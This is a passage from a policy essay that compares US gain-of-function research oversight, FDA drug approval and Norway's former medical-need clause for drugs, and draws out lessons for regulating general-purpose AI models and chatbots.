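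Evans accepts that the criterion can work in rare cases. For example, a test of whether a virus with one substituted protein would attach to human cells could work as well with a weakened virus as with a dangerous one. Most of the controversial experiments are different. Their defenders maintain that other methods can only suggest that a wild virus might acquire a dangerous ability, while a gain-of-function experiment can demonstrate it.

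The word "equally" causes a second problem. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, and another method would yield 90 percent of the knowledge at 1 percent of the risk, or 1 in a million. The fourth criterion does not rule out the experiment, because the safer method is not equally efficacious. The third criterion might not rule it out either, since it compares the experiment's benefits only with the experiment's own risks, and the benefits might be large. Yet researchers who chose the experiment would take on 99 percent of its risk to gain the last 10 percent of the knowledge. Under the same wording, an AI developer could argue that a smaller model with 90 percent of the ability is not equally efficacious.

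Evans considers several defenses of the criterion, including that policymakers should not guess which scientific questions deserve an answer as long as a project's benefits exceed its risks. He answers that funders routinely make such choices, and that defenders of these experiments justify them by their practical uses, such as vaccines and surveillance, so if the goal is a vaccine, other ways of developing it should count as alternatives. He cites an analysis that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out during the funding pause, which found gain-of-function methods uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in SARS and MERS research.

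One objection is that scientists should be free to choose their own questions. Evans replies that society already limits this freedom when other people are at risk, as in experiments on human subjects, and that asking a scientist to pick a safer question from a group of related ones is a small further limit.

Another defense relies on the advisory board's original advice, which told reviewers to look for methods that provide the "same or very similar information". This standard is broader than requiring methods to answer the same question. Evans replies that similarity depends on what the information is for. A catalog of mutations in one strain has few substitutes, but someone who wants to know which mutations are likely to appear in the wild may do better with other methods. In any case, the final policy kept only the narrower wording.

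The last reply is that the third criterion is enough by itself if reviewers demand a large enough surplus of benefit over risk. Evans objects that a surplus shows only that a project is better than doing nothing. In Evans's example, one experiment has a 90 percent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01 percent chance of starting a pandemic that kills a billion. Its expected net benefit is 9 million lives minus 100,000, or 8.9 million. A second experiment has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. Its expected net benefit is 8.91 million lives minus 1,000, or 8.909 million. Both experiments have an enormous surplus, but the second is better by 9,000 lives.

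The example makes its logical point, but it also suggests that such comparisons would be fragile in practice. If the chance of a pandemic were 0.009 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the first experiment would be preferable. Nobody can estimate the risk of a laboratory accident that precisely. A comparative test would be most useful where the gap is wide, as with a method that removes nearly all of the risk and sacrifices little knowledge. The "equally efficacious" wording is also most harmful in those cases.

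Evans proposes three possible changes. HHS could read the fourth criterion as covering any reasonable experiment that serves the same aims, or it could write the comparison into the third criterion. Or the government could fund research that ranks types of experiment by risk and describes when each is justified, building up something like case law. He would class the exempted MERS studies as justified, but not an experiment that took a bird flu virus never recorded in mammals and made it transmissible between them. All three changes would require scientists to say what they want an experiment to achieve beyond answering its own question. They would also give reviewers more influence over what scientists study, which defenders of the narrower wording want to avoid.

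### Three projects

By September 2022, nearly five years after the framework began, the department had reviewed three projects. NIAID had referred all of them.

Two of the three projects were bird flu studies that NIH had first funded in 2013. The 2014 pause applied to both, and the researchers spent the money on other work. NIAID referred them to the review group in 2018. The group found them acceptable with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIAID released the funds in 2019 on the condition that those changes were made. The third project, also on influenza, reached the group in 2019, and the group accepted part of the proposed work, subject to extra safety measures. NIAID went further than the group had asked and moved all of the money to approaches that did not involve enhanced pathogens.

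So the review refused no project outright, although it changed two and accepted only part of a third. The funder made the most restrictive decision, choosing a safer approach after the reviewers were willing to accept some of the riskier one. That is roughly the substitution Evans wanted, and it suggests that a funder can make it without a rule requiring it. At least one project therefore had alternatives, though perhaps not ones that would have answered the same question.

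Three projects is few compared with the 21 that the pause had affected. The comparison is rough, because the pause and the framework defined risky research differently, some of the 21 may have ended in the meantime, and some scientists may have avoided proposing such work. But GAO also found reason to doubt that the department was seeing every project it should, because nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials called the criteria well defined, yet NIAID had written its own guidance to help staff apply them.

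GAO also criticized the secrecy of the process. HHS did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials defended this by saying that agency staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that scientists would not want their unfunded ideas made public. GAO accepted that some information was sensitive but thought the department could share more. It recommended a standard for referral and more openness about the reviews, and still listed both recommendations as open in March 2025.

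The public did get a short account on the HHS website. It states that the two bird flu projects had no feasible, equally efficacious alternatives that posed less risk, which repeats the criterion almost word for word. It does not name the alternatives the group considered or explain why the group rejected them. Critics of purpose-and-need rules usually expect applicants to write boilerplate, but here the reviewer wrote it, and outsiders could not check the finding.

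The advisory board returned to the subject in the early 2020s with a draft report. It called on the government to widen the definition to include pathogens that are at least moderately transmissible, such as the virus that causes COVID-19, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The board warned that focusing on pathogens that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent could cause reviewers to overlook some research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) welcomed many of the proposals but told the board that the draft still left out several of the center's most important recommendations. By contrast, Gronvall argued in *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* that the proposed rules would severely damage the country's ability to prevent and treat infectious disease.

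### Estimating the benefit

The third criterion asked reviewers to weigh benefits against risks. *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (Greene and Casagrande, 2022) reports that reviewers already had methods for judging scientific merit, accidents and misuse, but no one had adopted a method for judging benefits to public health, so reviewers relied on expert opinion. The benefits that researchers claimed were often "vague or underspecified", and reviewers had no obvious way to settle disagreements between experts.

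Greene and Casagrande estimate how much good a project could do if it succeeded completely, rather than predicting what it will discover. They set this maximum at the harm the disease would otherwise cause, because research on the disease cannot prevent more harm than that. In purpose-and-need terms, the size of the need limits how valuable the purpose can be.

Their method is a flowchart of six yes-or-no questions, simple enough for a reviewer without specialist training. Some questions cover whether any form of the pathogen is circulating in people or domestic animals, has done so, or probably soon will. Others cover the same for the specific genetic variants that the project would study or create. A project on a disease that makes people ill today starts on the side of the chart with the most certain benefits, and one on an extinct virus starts on the other side. Projects also move down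 the chart if their variants are unlikely to evolve naturally. The result is one of five levels, from "more certain" to "extremely uncertain" benefits.

Research on a stand-in for a disease gets the same score as research on the disease itself, so work on a cat virus that resembles HIV counts as HIV research. Work that uses one pathogen to develop a treatment for another disease scores near the top, though Greene and Casagrande admit that such a project might still reveal techniques that someone could misuse. The score indicates how much risk reviewers should tolerate, but they must still judge scientific merit and both kinds of risk separately before deciding whether to fund the project.

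The method fills part of the gap. It would give a low score to a project that claims great public health value from a virus nobody expects to appear, and that could be enough to rule the project out. It would be less useful for comparing two projects on the same disease. The score is only an upper limit on a project's benefit, so both could receive the top score even if one repeated work that others had already done. Greene and Casagrande had discussed the idea with more than a dozen experts and officials, and proposed a workshop to try it on imaginary research proposals.

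A similar method for AI would face an additional difficulty because a general-purpose model is not tied to a single problem. A virus causes one disease, whose likely toll sets the ceiling, but an AI developer could name a very large need, such as cancer, and claim a correspondingly high ceiling.

### From review to a ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy to replace the 2017 framework and the older rules on dual-use research. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set an effective date of May 6, 2025. The policy brought more studies under special review but was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

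Both camps saw merit in the policy. Gigi Gronvall, who had attacked the earlier proposals, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was cautiously optimistic, though much would depend on how officials interpreted it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, wrote with two colleagues that the policy would do much to improve oversight, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024). Secrecy remained a complaint because the government still did not plan to publish detailed information about the research it evaluated.

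On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. The order required agencies to revise or replace the policy, according to *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a page from ASPR, the HHS agency for emergency preparedness. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". In June, NIH announced that it would terminate or suspend such work, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH defined the work as research that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible, without mentioning the research's purpose or benefits.

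The suspensions reached well beyond pandemic viruses. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. In about a year, the order stopped far more research than the 2017 review had examined in its first five years. This does not mean that the order selected projects better, and scientists quoted in the article thought that the suspensions were blocking low-risk research.

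The replacement came in July 2026. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
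- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or more transmissible;
- changing the species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct agent.

Borderline projects go to a new independent board. The scientist and the institution must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits, and the board makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. The board's main task is to check that the project is not in the prohibited category. The 2017 reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if the case for it was good enough. Under the 2026 policy, an experiment that meets the definition of the prohibited category should not be approved however good the case for it, and the "equally efficacious alternative" test is gone. A footnote to the definition does say that the value of research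 leading to medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm. A determined applicant could probably use that footnote to argue need, by claiming that the benefits keep the project outside the definition.

Parts of the policy respond to problems that GAO had found. The board must name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists declared that the rules did not apply, so it no longer depends entirely on referrals. The policy also defines research as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", though experts could still disagree about what is trivial. After a violation, an institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more life sciences funding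 for up to five years.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, including work that designs new biological agents, unless it involves foreign countries or organizations on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House office will instead convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. The ban also largely excludes privately funded laboratory work, and according to the policy, stopping that work would require new legislation.

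One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended in mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180, which would end in mid-January 2027. Research suspended under the 2025 order stays suspended until both the guidance and the new board are in place.

### The argument over scope

Many scientists object that they can't tell what the rules cover. Several experts said the 2025 order's wording was vague and could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The 2026 policy drew the same complaint. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who supports stricter rules, said agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American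 Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The society's strategy chief told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

Supporters of wider coverage answer that narrow rules let important research escape oversight. The older dual-use policies applied to listed pathogens, and adding a new one takes time. GAO found that HHS was reluctant to add the COVID-19 virus to its list of regulated agents during the pandemic because the extra reporting and inspections would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories. A definition based on consequences can cover a new virus immediately. Research without federal funding could also fall outside the rules. When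 Boston University researchers tested a laboratory-made version of the COVID-19 virus in 2022, the university said the study was not covered by the federal rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Officials also dispute that the new policy is unclear. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes it as replacing several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard".

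The case for wider coverage is good if coverage means review. A broad definition does little harm when reviewers can approve the useful projects it covers, but much more when everything it covers is banned, because any mistake in the wording then stops research that nobody meant to stop. Tuberculosis is the clearest example. On Greene and Casagrande's chart, most tuberculosis research would start on the side with the most certain benefits, because the disease is making people ill now. Under the 2026 policy, a project that might produce a drug-resistant strain could lose its funding despite those benefits, even if its purpose was to learn how to treat such strains.

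## Drug approval and the stated indication

Before selling a new drug, a company must name a particular benefit and show in trials that patients get it. US drug law thus avoids much of the difficulty faced by reviewers of pathogen research, who had to weigh benefits that scientists described vaguely and nobody had measured.

A drug's indication is a statement of its benefit. It names the disease or condition, who should take the drug and how they should use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the indication before the company can market the drug. An indication must be specific enough to test in a trial, such as "to treat moderate to severe acute pain in adults" rather than "to improve health."

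### How a claim becomes a test

Congress reached this rule in stages. In 1910 the government seized a large quantity of Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, a worthless product, but lost in court because the judge held that the 1906 drug law did not cover claims about effectiveness. A 1912 amendment covered them, but officials had to prove that a claim was fraudulent as well as false, according to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. In 1938 Congress required safety testing before sale, after a medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed more than a hundred people. It added the requirement to show effectiveness in 1962, after the tranquilizer thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects in Europe, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013) explains.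 Since then the burden of proof has been on the company rather than on officials.

The company, called the sponsor, first applies to test the drug in people. Its application sets out the study plan, the lead investigator's qualifications and how participants will be protected. After the trials, the sponsor applies to sell the drug and officials examine the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes how the sponsor and officials agree on the trial's endpoints, the outcomes that will show whether the drug worked. An endpoint might be survival time, the risk of a heart attack or the patient's rating of pain.

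The legal standard is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Under the definition quoted in the FDA's draft guide for sponsors, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), well-controlled studies must allow qualified experts to conclude that the drug "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have" when used as the label directs. The studies need a comparison group because some patients recover anyway and others feel better because they expect to.

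Regulators judge a drug against the purpose its sponsor claims for it. This test is much stricter than the ones in environmental law that also rely on the applicant's own stated purpose, because the sponsor has to show by experiment that the drug achieves that purpose.

To be approved, a drug must be shown to be safe as well as effective. Every drug has some harmful effects, so the FDA calls a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. The stated purpose therefore also determines how much harm the agency will tolerate. Nausea and hair loss might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in one for mild headaches.

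The FDA used to expect two well-controlled trials as a rule to show that a drug works, but its June 2026 draft guidance makes one trial plus confirmatory evidence the normal route, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Confirmatory evidence can come from animal studies, related diseases or other drugs of the same class. Analysts at the bank RBC expected "more evolution than revolution", according to BioSpace's *It's Official*, though others criticized the change.

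### One painkiller's path to approval

Suzetrigine, sold as Journavx, is a painkiller that blocks pain signals before they reach the brain. The FDA approved it in January 2025 to treat moderate to severe acute pain in adults.

The sponsor began with two smaller trials, one of 303 people recovering from an abdominoplasty (a tummy tuck) and one of 274 recovering from bunion removal. Only the high dose clearly beat a placebo, according to *Suzetrigine*, a review of the drug's trials. The sponsor then ran two larger trials after the same operations, with 1,118 and 1,073 participants. Another review, also titled *Suzetrigine*, explains that researchers often use these operations to test painkillers because the pain afterwards follows a consistent course.

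Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 over two days. The main endpoint was the total reduction in each patient's pain from its starting level, weighted by time, so a patient whose pain stayed one point lower for all 48 hours would score 48. Suzetrigine beat the placebo by 48.4 points after abdominoplasty and by 29.3 after bunion surgery, or an average of about 1 point and 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. The drug also worked sooner. After abdominoplasty, the median patient felt a two-point improvement after 119 minutes, compared with 480 minutes on the placebo.

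The trials also gave some patients an existing treatment, the opioid hydrocodone combined with acetaminophen. Suzetrigine did not relieve pain significantly better than this combination, though it caused less nausea and vomiting, according to *From ion channel biology to clinical practice*. After bunion surgery, the opioid combination did better in one analysis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for patients' use of ibuprofen. The comparison was only a secondary outcome. According to *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine*, the sponsor had not specified how much worse suzetrigine could be and still count as equivalent.

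None of this prevented approval, because the sponsor claimed that the drug relieves acute pain and the trials showed that it does. The best argument that patients needed another painkiller is that this one is not an opioid, so it might spare some of them an addiction. A 48-hour trial could not have tested that argument, and the law did not require the sponsor to make it.

The indication covers acute pain of every kind, which is broader than the evidence, since the main trials covered only pain after two types of operation. It does not cover the chronic nerve pain that diabetes can cause, which the sponsor has studied in a separate trial of 192 people.

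### What the sponsor does not have to show

Suppose a standard painkiller lowers pain by three points, a new one by two and a placebo by one. The new drug is worse than the old one, but it beats the placebo and could win approval if it were safe enough. A sponsor does not have to show that its drug is better than existing treatments or that patients lack a good one. (Norway's regulator did for many years ask whether a new drug was needed.)

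The FDA's test allows "me-too" drugs, which resemble a drug already on sale and treat the same condition. A me-too drug may help patients who cannot tolerate the original, and competition may lower the price. But some me-too drugs may add very little benefit while taking up research money and trial volunteers. The test does not distinguish between these cases, because both kinds of drug can be effective for their stated indications.

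Placebos also serve a scientific purpose. The FDA notes that if a new drug performs about as well as an old one, both may have worked in that trial or neither may have. A placebo group helps show which. But a trial can compare a new drug with both a placebo and an existing drug, as the suzetrigine trials did, so the need for a placebo group does not explain why the law does not require added benefit over existing drugs.

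The FDA does consider alternatives for at least one technology with a wide range of possible uses. Gene-editing developers must specify the intended uses. The agency allows human trials of the technology only in a few cases where other treatments are riskier or much less likely to succeed, according to *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper on applying the FDA's methods to AI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

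### The drugs that failed

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on the market. The FDA had approved thousands of them since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to find out which ones worked. Reviewers examined more than 3,000 products and over 16,000 therapeutic claims. According to the agency's history of its drug center, by 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective (about a third of those decided), with 167 cases pending.

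The review is probably the best evidence that a benefit requirement can constrain an industry. Under most such rules, nobody can see the weak projects that applicants never proposed. But these companies had developed their products before the requirement existed, so the review showed what they sold when they did not have to prove it worked.

The count may understate the effect. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, a drug could pass if it worked for one of the uses on its label, even if it failed for others. The decisions also applied to a larger number of similar products that had entered the market without approval. On the other hand, a product failed if it lacked good evidence that it worked, even if no evidence showed that it was ineffective. Some makers of cheap old drugs may have decided that a modern trial would cost more than the drug was worth.

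Removing a product could also take decades. One of the last cases concerned tablets that combined estrogen with a male hormone, for menopausal symptoms that estrogen alone had not relieved. Two companies asked for hearings in 2003. One gave up in 2011 and the other in August 2025, and the FDA published its final decision in May 2026, more than fifty years after the matter began. While the case was open, the agency let the two companies sell their tablets but refused applications for generic copies, as Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice on Estrogen-Androgen Fixed-Combination Drug Products* (2026) recounts. In August 2026 the agency postponed the decision's effective date for a second time, according to the notice *Drugs for Human Use* (2026).

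A few other cases remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs stay on sale until the agency decides. A rule for AI would face the same problem if it took effect after companies had released some models. The regulator would have to remove models that people already used, or let them stay while newer ones faced a test.

### The cost in delay

Critics argue that the FDA causes more deaths than it prevents, because patients die waiting for good drugs and companies never develop others. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) bases this argument on three comparisons.

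One kind of study compares the years before and after the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman made this comparison in an early cost-benefit study in 1973 and concluded that the law's effectiveness requirement had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. But other things changed too. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and they might have become more cautious under any law. Congress also wanted part of the reduction. If a third of new drugs had no proven effect, keeping them out would cut the count by a third without depriving patients of anything known to work. A larger fall would be harder to defend, though the older products under review included many combinations and may be a poor guide to new compounds.

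Another approach compares the availability and safety of drugs in the United States and other countries. This avoids some of the problems of comparing different decades, but countries differ in prices, patents and medical habits as well as in drug law. Defenders of the FDA can also cite thalidomide, which is good evidence for reviewing safety but little evidence about whether to require proof of benefit. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to clear the drug despite pressure from the company, and the delay spared many American families from the birth defects it caused. Her objection was to the safety data, which the FDA reviewed under the 1938 law.

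Critics also point to drugs that doctors prescribe for uses the FDA has not approved. They argue that if doctors can judge those uses for themselves, doctors could judge new drugs too. But these drugs have already passed a safety review and proved effective for at least one use, so doctors have some evidence to work from.

The effectiveness requirement is expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service, bringing a drug through review can take many years and hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for clinical trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that such costs favor large companies and steer research toward diseases that are profitable to treat. It is therefore plausible that some useful drugs are lost, but this evidence does not show how much of that loss comes from the effectiveness requirement.

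The trials also produced knowledge. Steven Galson, as director of the FDA's drug center, said that many drugs sold before 1962 were "ineffective for their labeled uses" and called the agency's contribution to evidence-based medicine its greatest achievement (FDA). An agency official could be expected to praise the agency, but the review of older drugs supports his claim that many were ineffective.

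### Use outside the label

A doctor prescribes a drug off-label when prescribing it for an unapproved disease or age group, or at an unapproved dose. A widely cited estimate is that about one in five US prescriptions is off-label. This is a clear case of purpose drift, since patients receive the drug for a use other than the one the sponsor proved.

Off-label prescribing is lawful because the FDA regulates what companies sell and how they market it, and leaves medical practice largely to doctors. A doctor treating a rare disease may have no approved drug to offer, and a sponsor may never pay for the trial needed to get one approved. When prescribing off-label, the doctor still has a professional duty to the patient, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a use with poor evidence. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defense when the FDA's review has been too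 weak.

Drug companies have less freedom than doctors, because they may not promote a drug for a use that the FDA has not approved. If they do, the agency can impose large fines or refuse to approve their future products. But restricting promotion restricts speech, so companies can challenge these rules under the First Amendment. The AI Now Institute suggests that an AI law might therefore do better to regulate sales rather than promotion.

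Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but a company that wants to promote a new use must apply again with new evidence. In 2026, after a preliminary review of published trials, the FDA invited makers of testosterone treatments to seek approval for low libido in some men. It said the new indication would need its own substantial evidence.

A company can get the FDA to clear a medical device quickly by showing that it resembles an earlier one. Each new device then becomes a comparison for the next, and after several generations the use may no longer match the one the FDA first approved. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this "predicate creep". The same could happen with AI if a regulator approved each model simply because it resembled the last one.

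### Chatbots without a medical purpose

People ask general-purpose chatbots about symptoms, test results and doses, while the companies that make them typically say that the chatbot is no substitute for a doctor. This disclaimer matters legally because, in 2026, whether software counts as a medical device still depends on what its maker intends. The definition that the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes covers software "intended to be used for one or more medical purposes". Regulators can look beyond a disclaimer to advertising and other evidence of intent, but a company that avoids medical claims has a good chance of staying outside device law.

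A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on a general model may have to prove that the tool is safe and effective, but the company behind the model can, without medical review, offer the public a chatbot that gives the same answer to the same question.

Consulting a general chatbot about a medical problem differs from off-label prescribing. An off-label drug has at least one proven use, a known dose and usually a doctor who chose it for a particular patient. A general chatbot may have no approved medical use, and the patient may consult it alone. Its maker can also learn much more about actual use than a drug company can, because the conversations often run through the maker's computers.

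A regulator could treat widespread, known use as intended use. That would cover uses that companies never stated, but it would also cover search engines and perhaps medical encyclopedias, which people have long used to diagnose themselves. A narrower rule might apply only when a company designs or advertises features for health questions. Companies would then have a reason to improve medical answers without disclosing it, which would leave patients with less information about how good the answers are.

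### Borrowing the drug model for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general models on which other products run, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It found that the models are at least as complex as those devices and may pose risks as severe, and it recommended requiring approval before release. The regulator would start with light requirements and strong transparency rules, learn from the applications, and set firmer thresholds once good tests existed. Some high-risk products built on the models would need separate approval.

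The AI Now Institute puts more weight on benefits. It argues that a regulator cannot tell whether benefits outweigh harms without evidence of the benefits, which it says AI companies have not provided. It says developers should have to explain which problems a system addresses and what good it does, and that profit or growth should not be the main measure. The institute also values the information that approval produces, because drug companies had to learn a great deal about their products before they could sell them. It takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It quotes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who say licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to "technological stagnation".

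Other proposals would require approval, as the FDA does, but not evidence of benefit. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the FDA's staged process as a model for controlling training, the release of a model's weights and online access. Companies would have to demonstrate safety at these points.

The main objection to a benefit test is that a general-purpose model has no indication. The AI Now Institute largely accepts this, noting that some uses can't be foreseen and that the makers seldom make claims specific enough to test. It would apply FDA-style review mainly to finished products and require documentation from the companies that build the underlying models. The Ada Lovelace Institute still wants the models themselves to require approval, though it acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings. Unlike drugs, AI systems also change after release.

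A developer could answer the objection by naming several uses and proving each one. The reviewers of the 1960s handled about five claims per product, so having many claims would not make review unworkable. Choosing the endpoints would be harder. A high score on a medical exam resembles what drug regulators call a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumor size that may predict a benefit to patients but does not measure it directly. The FDA prefers to measure how patients feel, function or survive where it can. The equivalent for AI would be a trial of whether patients with access to the model got better care. Such a trial would take longer than an exam, and its results might be out of date by the time it finished.

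Even a good trial would establish only whether a model works for the use tested. A drug company must claim a specific use before it can sell a drug, and the label then limits what the company may promote. An AI developer under the same requirement could choose a use that is easy to prove, such as summarizing documents, and release a model that people would use for many other purposes. Most use would then be off-label from the first day, usually with no doctor to decide who should have the model and no insurer to refuse payment when it did not work.

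## Norway's rule that a new drug must be needed

From 1941 until the end of 1993, Norway could keep a drug off the market because the country did not need it, even if the company had shown that the drug was safe and effective. This rule, known as the medical need clause, was a public-need gate like the strictest rule in the bridge example, and officials applied it to a whole industry. US drug law requires proof of safety and effectiveness, but not of need.

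### Origins

Hobæk and Lie (2019), in *Less Is More*, traced the clause through the archives of the Norwegian health authorities to a 1928 law that required approval before anyone could sell a factory-made drug. The drug had to be "medically justified", its price had to be in proportion to its value, and its advertising had to be appropriate. Lawmakers were worried about waste, whereas the US Congress in 1938 was responding to a poisoning. The papers for the Norwegian bill described doctors and pharmacists as "defenseless" against a "flood of bogus drugs".

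In 1938 Parliament changed the requirement to "medically justified and needed". Adding "needed" now looks radical, but hardly anyone mentioned it in the parliamentary debates and the press did not argue about it. Officials had already been reading "medically justified" to mean much the same thing. The change took effect in 1941. Neither the law nor the detailed regulations defined "needed".

### How officials judged need

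Karl Evang, the director of health from 1938 to 1972, worked out what "need" meant in practice. He appointed a council of doctors and pharmacists he trusted, led its monthly meetings and made the final decision on each drug. From 1964 he shared this power with a five-member Specialties Board, which he headed. Specialists advised the board anonymously.

*Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016) describes how the regulator assessed need first and evaluated a drug further only if it found one. If it approved the drug, it negotiated a price, and a state wholesaler with a monopoly added the drug to its stock. Approval lasted five years, after which the company had to show quality, safety, efficacy and need again or risk losing its place on the market. The rules did not formally require clinical trials, but a company had to compare its drug with existing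 products, so it needed some kind of trial data.

For a copy of a drug already on sale, the board asked how many versions the country could use. An official memo from 1953 gave the usual number as two or three, and a later account gave it as five to seven. The board allowed eleven brands of penicillin because the drug was so important. It normally counted a cheaper version of an identical drug as needed. A new substance had to offer something that existing drugs did not, and the board could choose how wide a range of existing drugs to compare it with.

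A company could complain, and the board sometimes discussed a drug several times, but the company could not appeal the decision on its merits. When critics objected to this in 1964, Evang replied that the board brought together the best medical knowledge in the country, so nobody was qualified to overrule it. Companies still had some room to bargain. In one case the board rejected an antibiotic as unneeded but said it would reconsider if the company lowered the price.

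Doctors could also get an unapproved drug by applying for a special licence for a particular patient. Officials refused very few applications. In 1977 they granted 16,000, and the drugs involved made up 2.4 percent of national drug spending, a share that could reach 20 percent in some large regional hospitals. The licences made the clause much easier for doctors to tolerate. However, a Norwegian doctor could import an unapproved drug only if someone had developed it and was selling it in another country. Brooks and Geyer acknowledge that Norway may have been "free-riding" on its neighbors' looser rules.

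### The drugs Norway refused

Between 1981 and 1983 the regulator rejected about 40 percent of applications. Lack of need played a part in about 60 percent of those rejections, or roughly one in four of all applications. These figures come from Bjørn Jøldal, who ran the health administration's pharmaceutical division from 1964 to 1991, so he was well placed to know but hardly neutral. Even as a rough estimate, the rate is far higher than any in the record of US environmental or pathogen review.

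Some of the first disputes were about penicillin. In 1946 companies applied to sell it in new forms, including pastilles. Evang's council worried that casual use would breed resistant bacteria, as had happened with the older sulfa drugs, although nobody had yet clearly shown this in patients. A Danish doctor whom Evang consulted warned against "a population uncritically munching penicillin". The council at first refused several products, then reluctantly approved them but allowed each prescription to be used only once.

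The regulator also opposed pills that combined several drugs in fixed proportions, because they encouraged doctors to treat patients without a proper diagnosis. It could keep such pills off the market from the start, whereas the Food and Drug Administration in the United States had to remove combination antibiotics that doctors were already prescribing widely.

Norway was strictest with cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that grew quickly in the 1970s. It approved three between 1965 and 1971. Those were still the only ones listed in the industry's drug manual in 1979, and the regulator had rejected at least ten others as unneeded. According to Hobæk and Lie, a new cephalosporin had to be the drug of choice in some situation, out of all the antibiotics on the market. Old-fashioned penicillin was usually preferred because it acts on a narrower range of bacteria. Suzetrigine, the painkiller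 that did not clearly outperform an opioid combination, would have had difficulty passing a test like this. Its maker would probably have had to prove that patients needed a non-opioid.

Independent drug bulletins in Britain and the United States often agreed with the reviewers that the same antibiotics were unnecessary. But the bulletins could only advise doctors, while the Norwegian board could keep the drugs out of the country.

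There is also some evidence that the clause deterred applications. By the middle of 1993, companies knew that it would end in January, and they held back applications to wait for the new rules. Officials told Brooks and Geyer that 173 applications then arrived in December, compared with about 380 in a normal year. Companies evidently expected some of their drugs to do better without a need test.

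### How the clause ended

Norway signed the European Economic Area agreement in 1992, which brought it into the European single market without joining the European Union. European law allowed regulators to consider only a drug's quality, safety and efficacy. To comply with the agreement, Norway had to abolish its need clause and its wholesale monopoly. The European Community had considered a need clause of its own in 1963 but dropped it under heavy pressure from industry.

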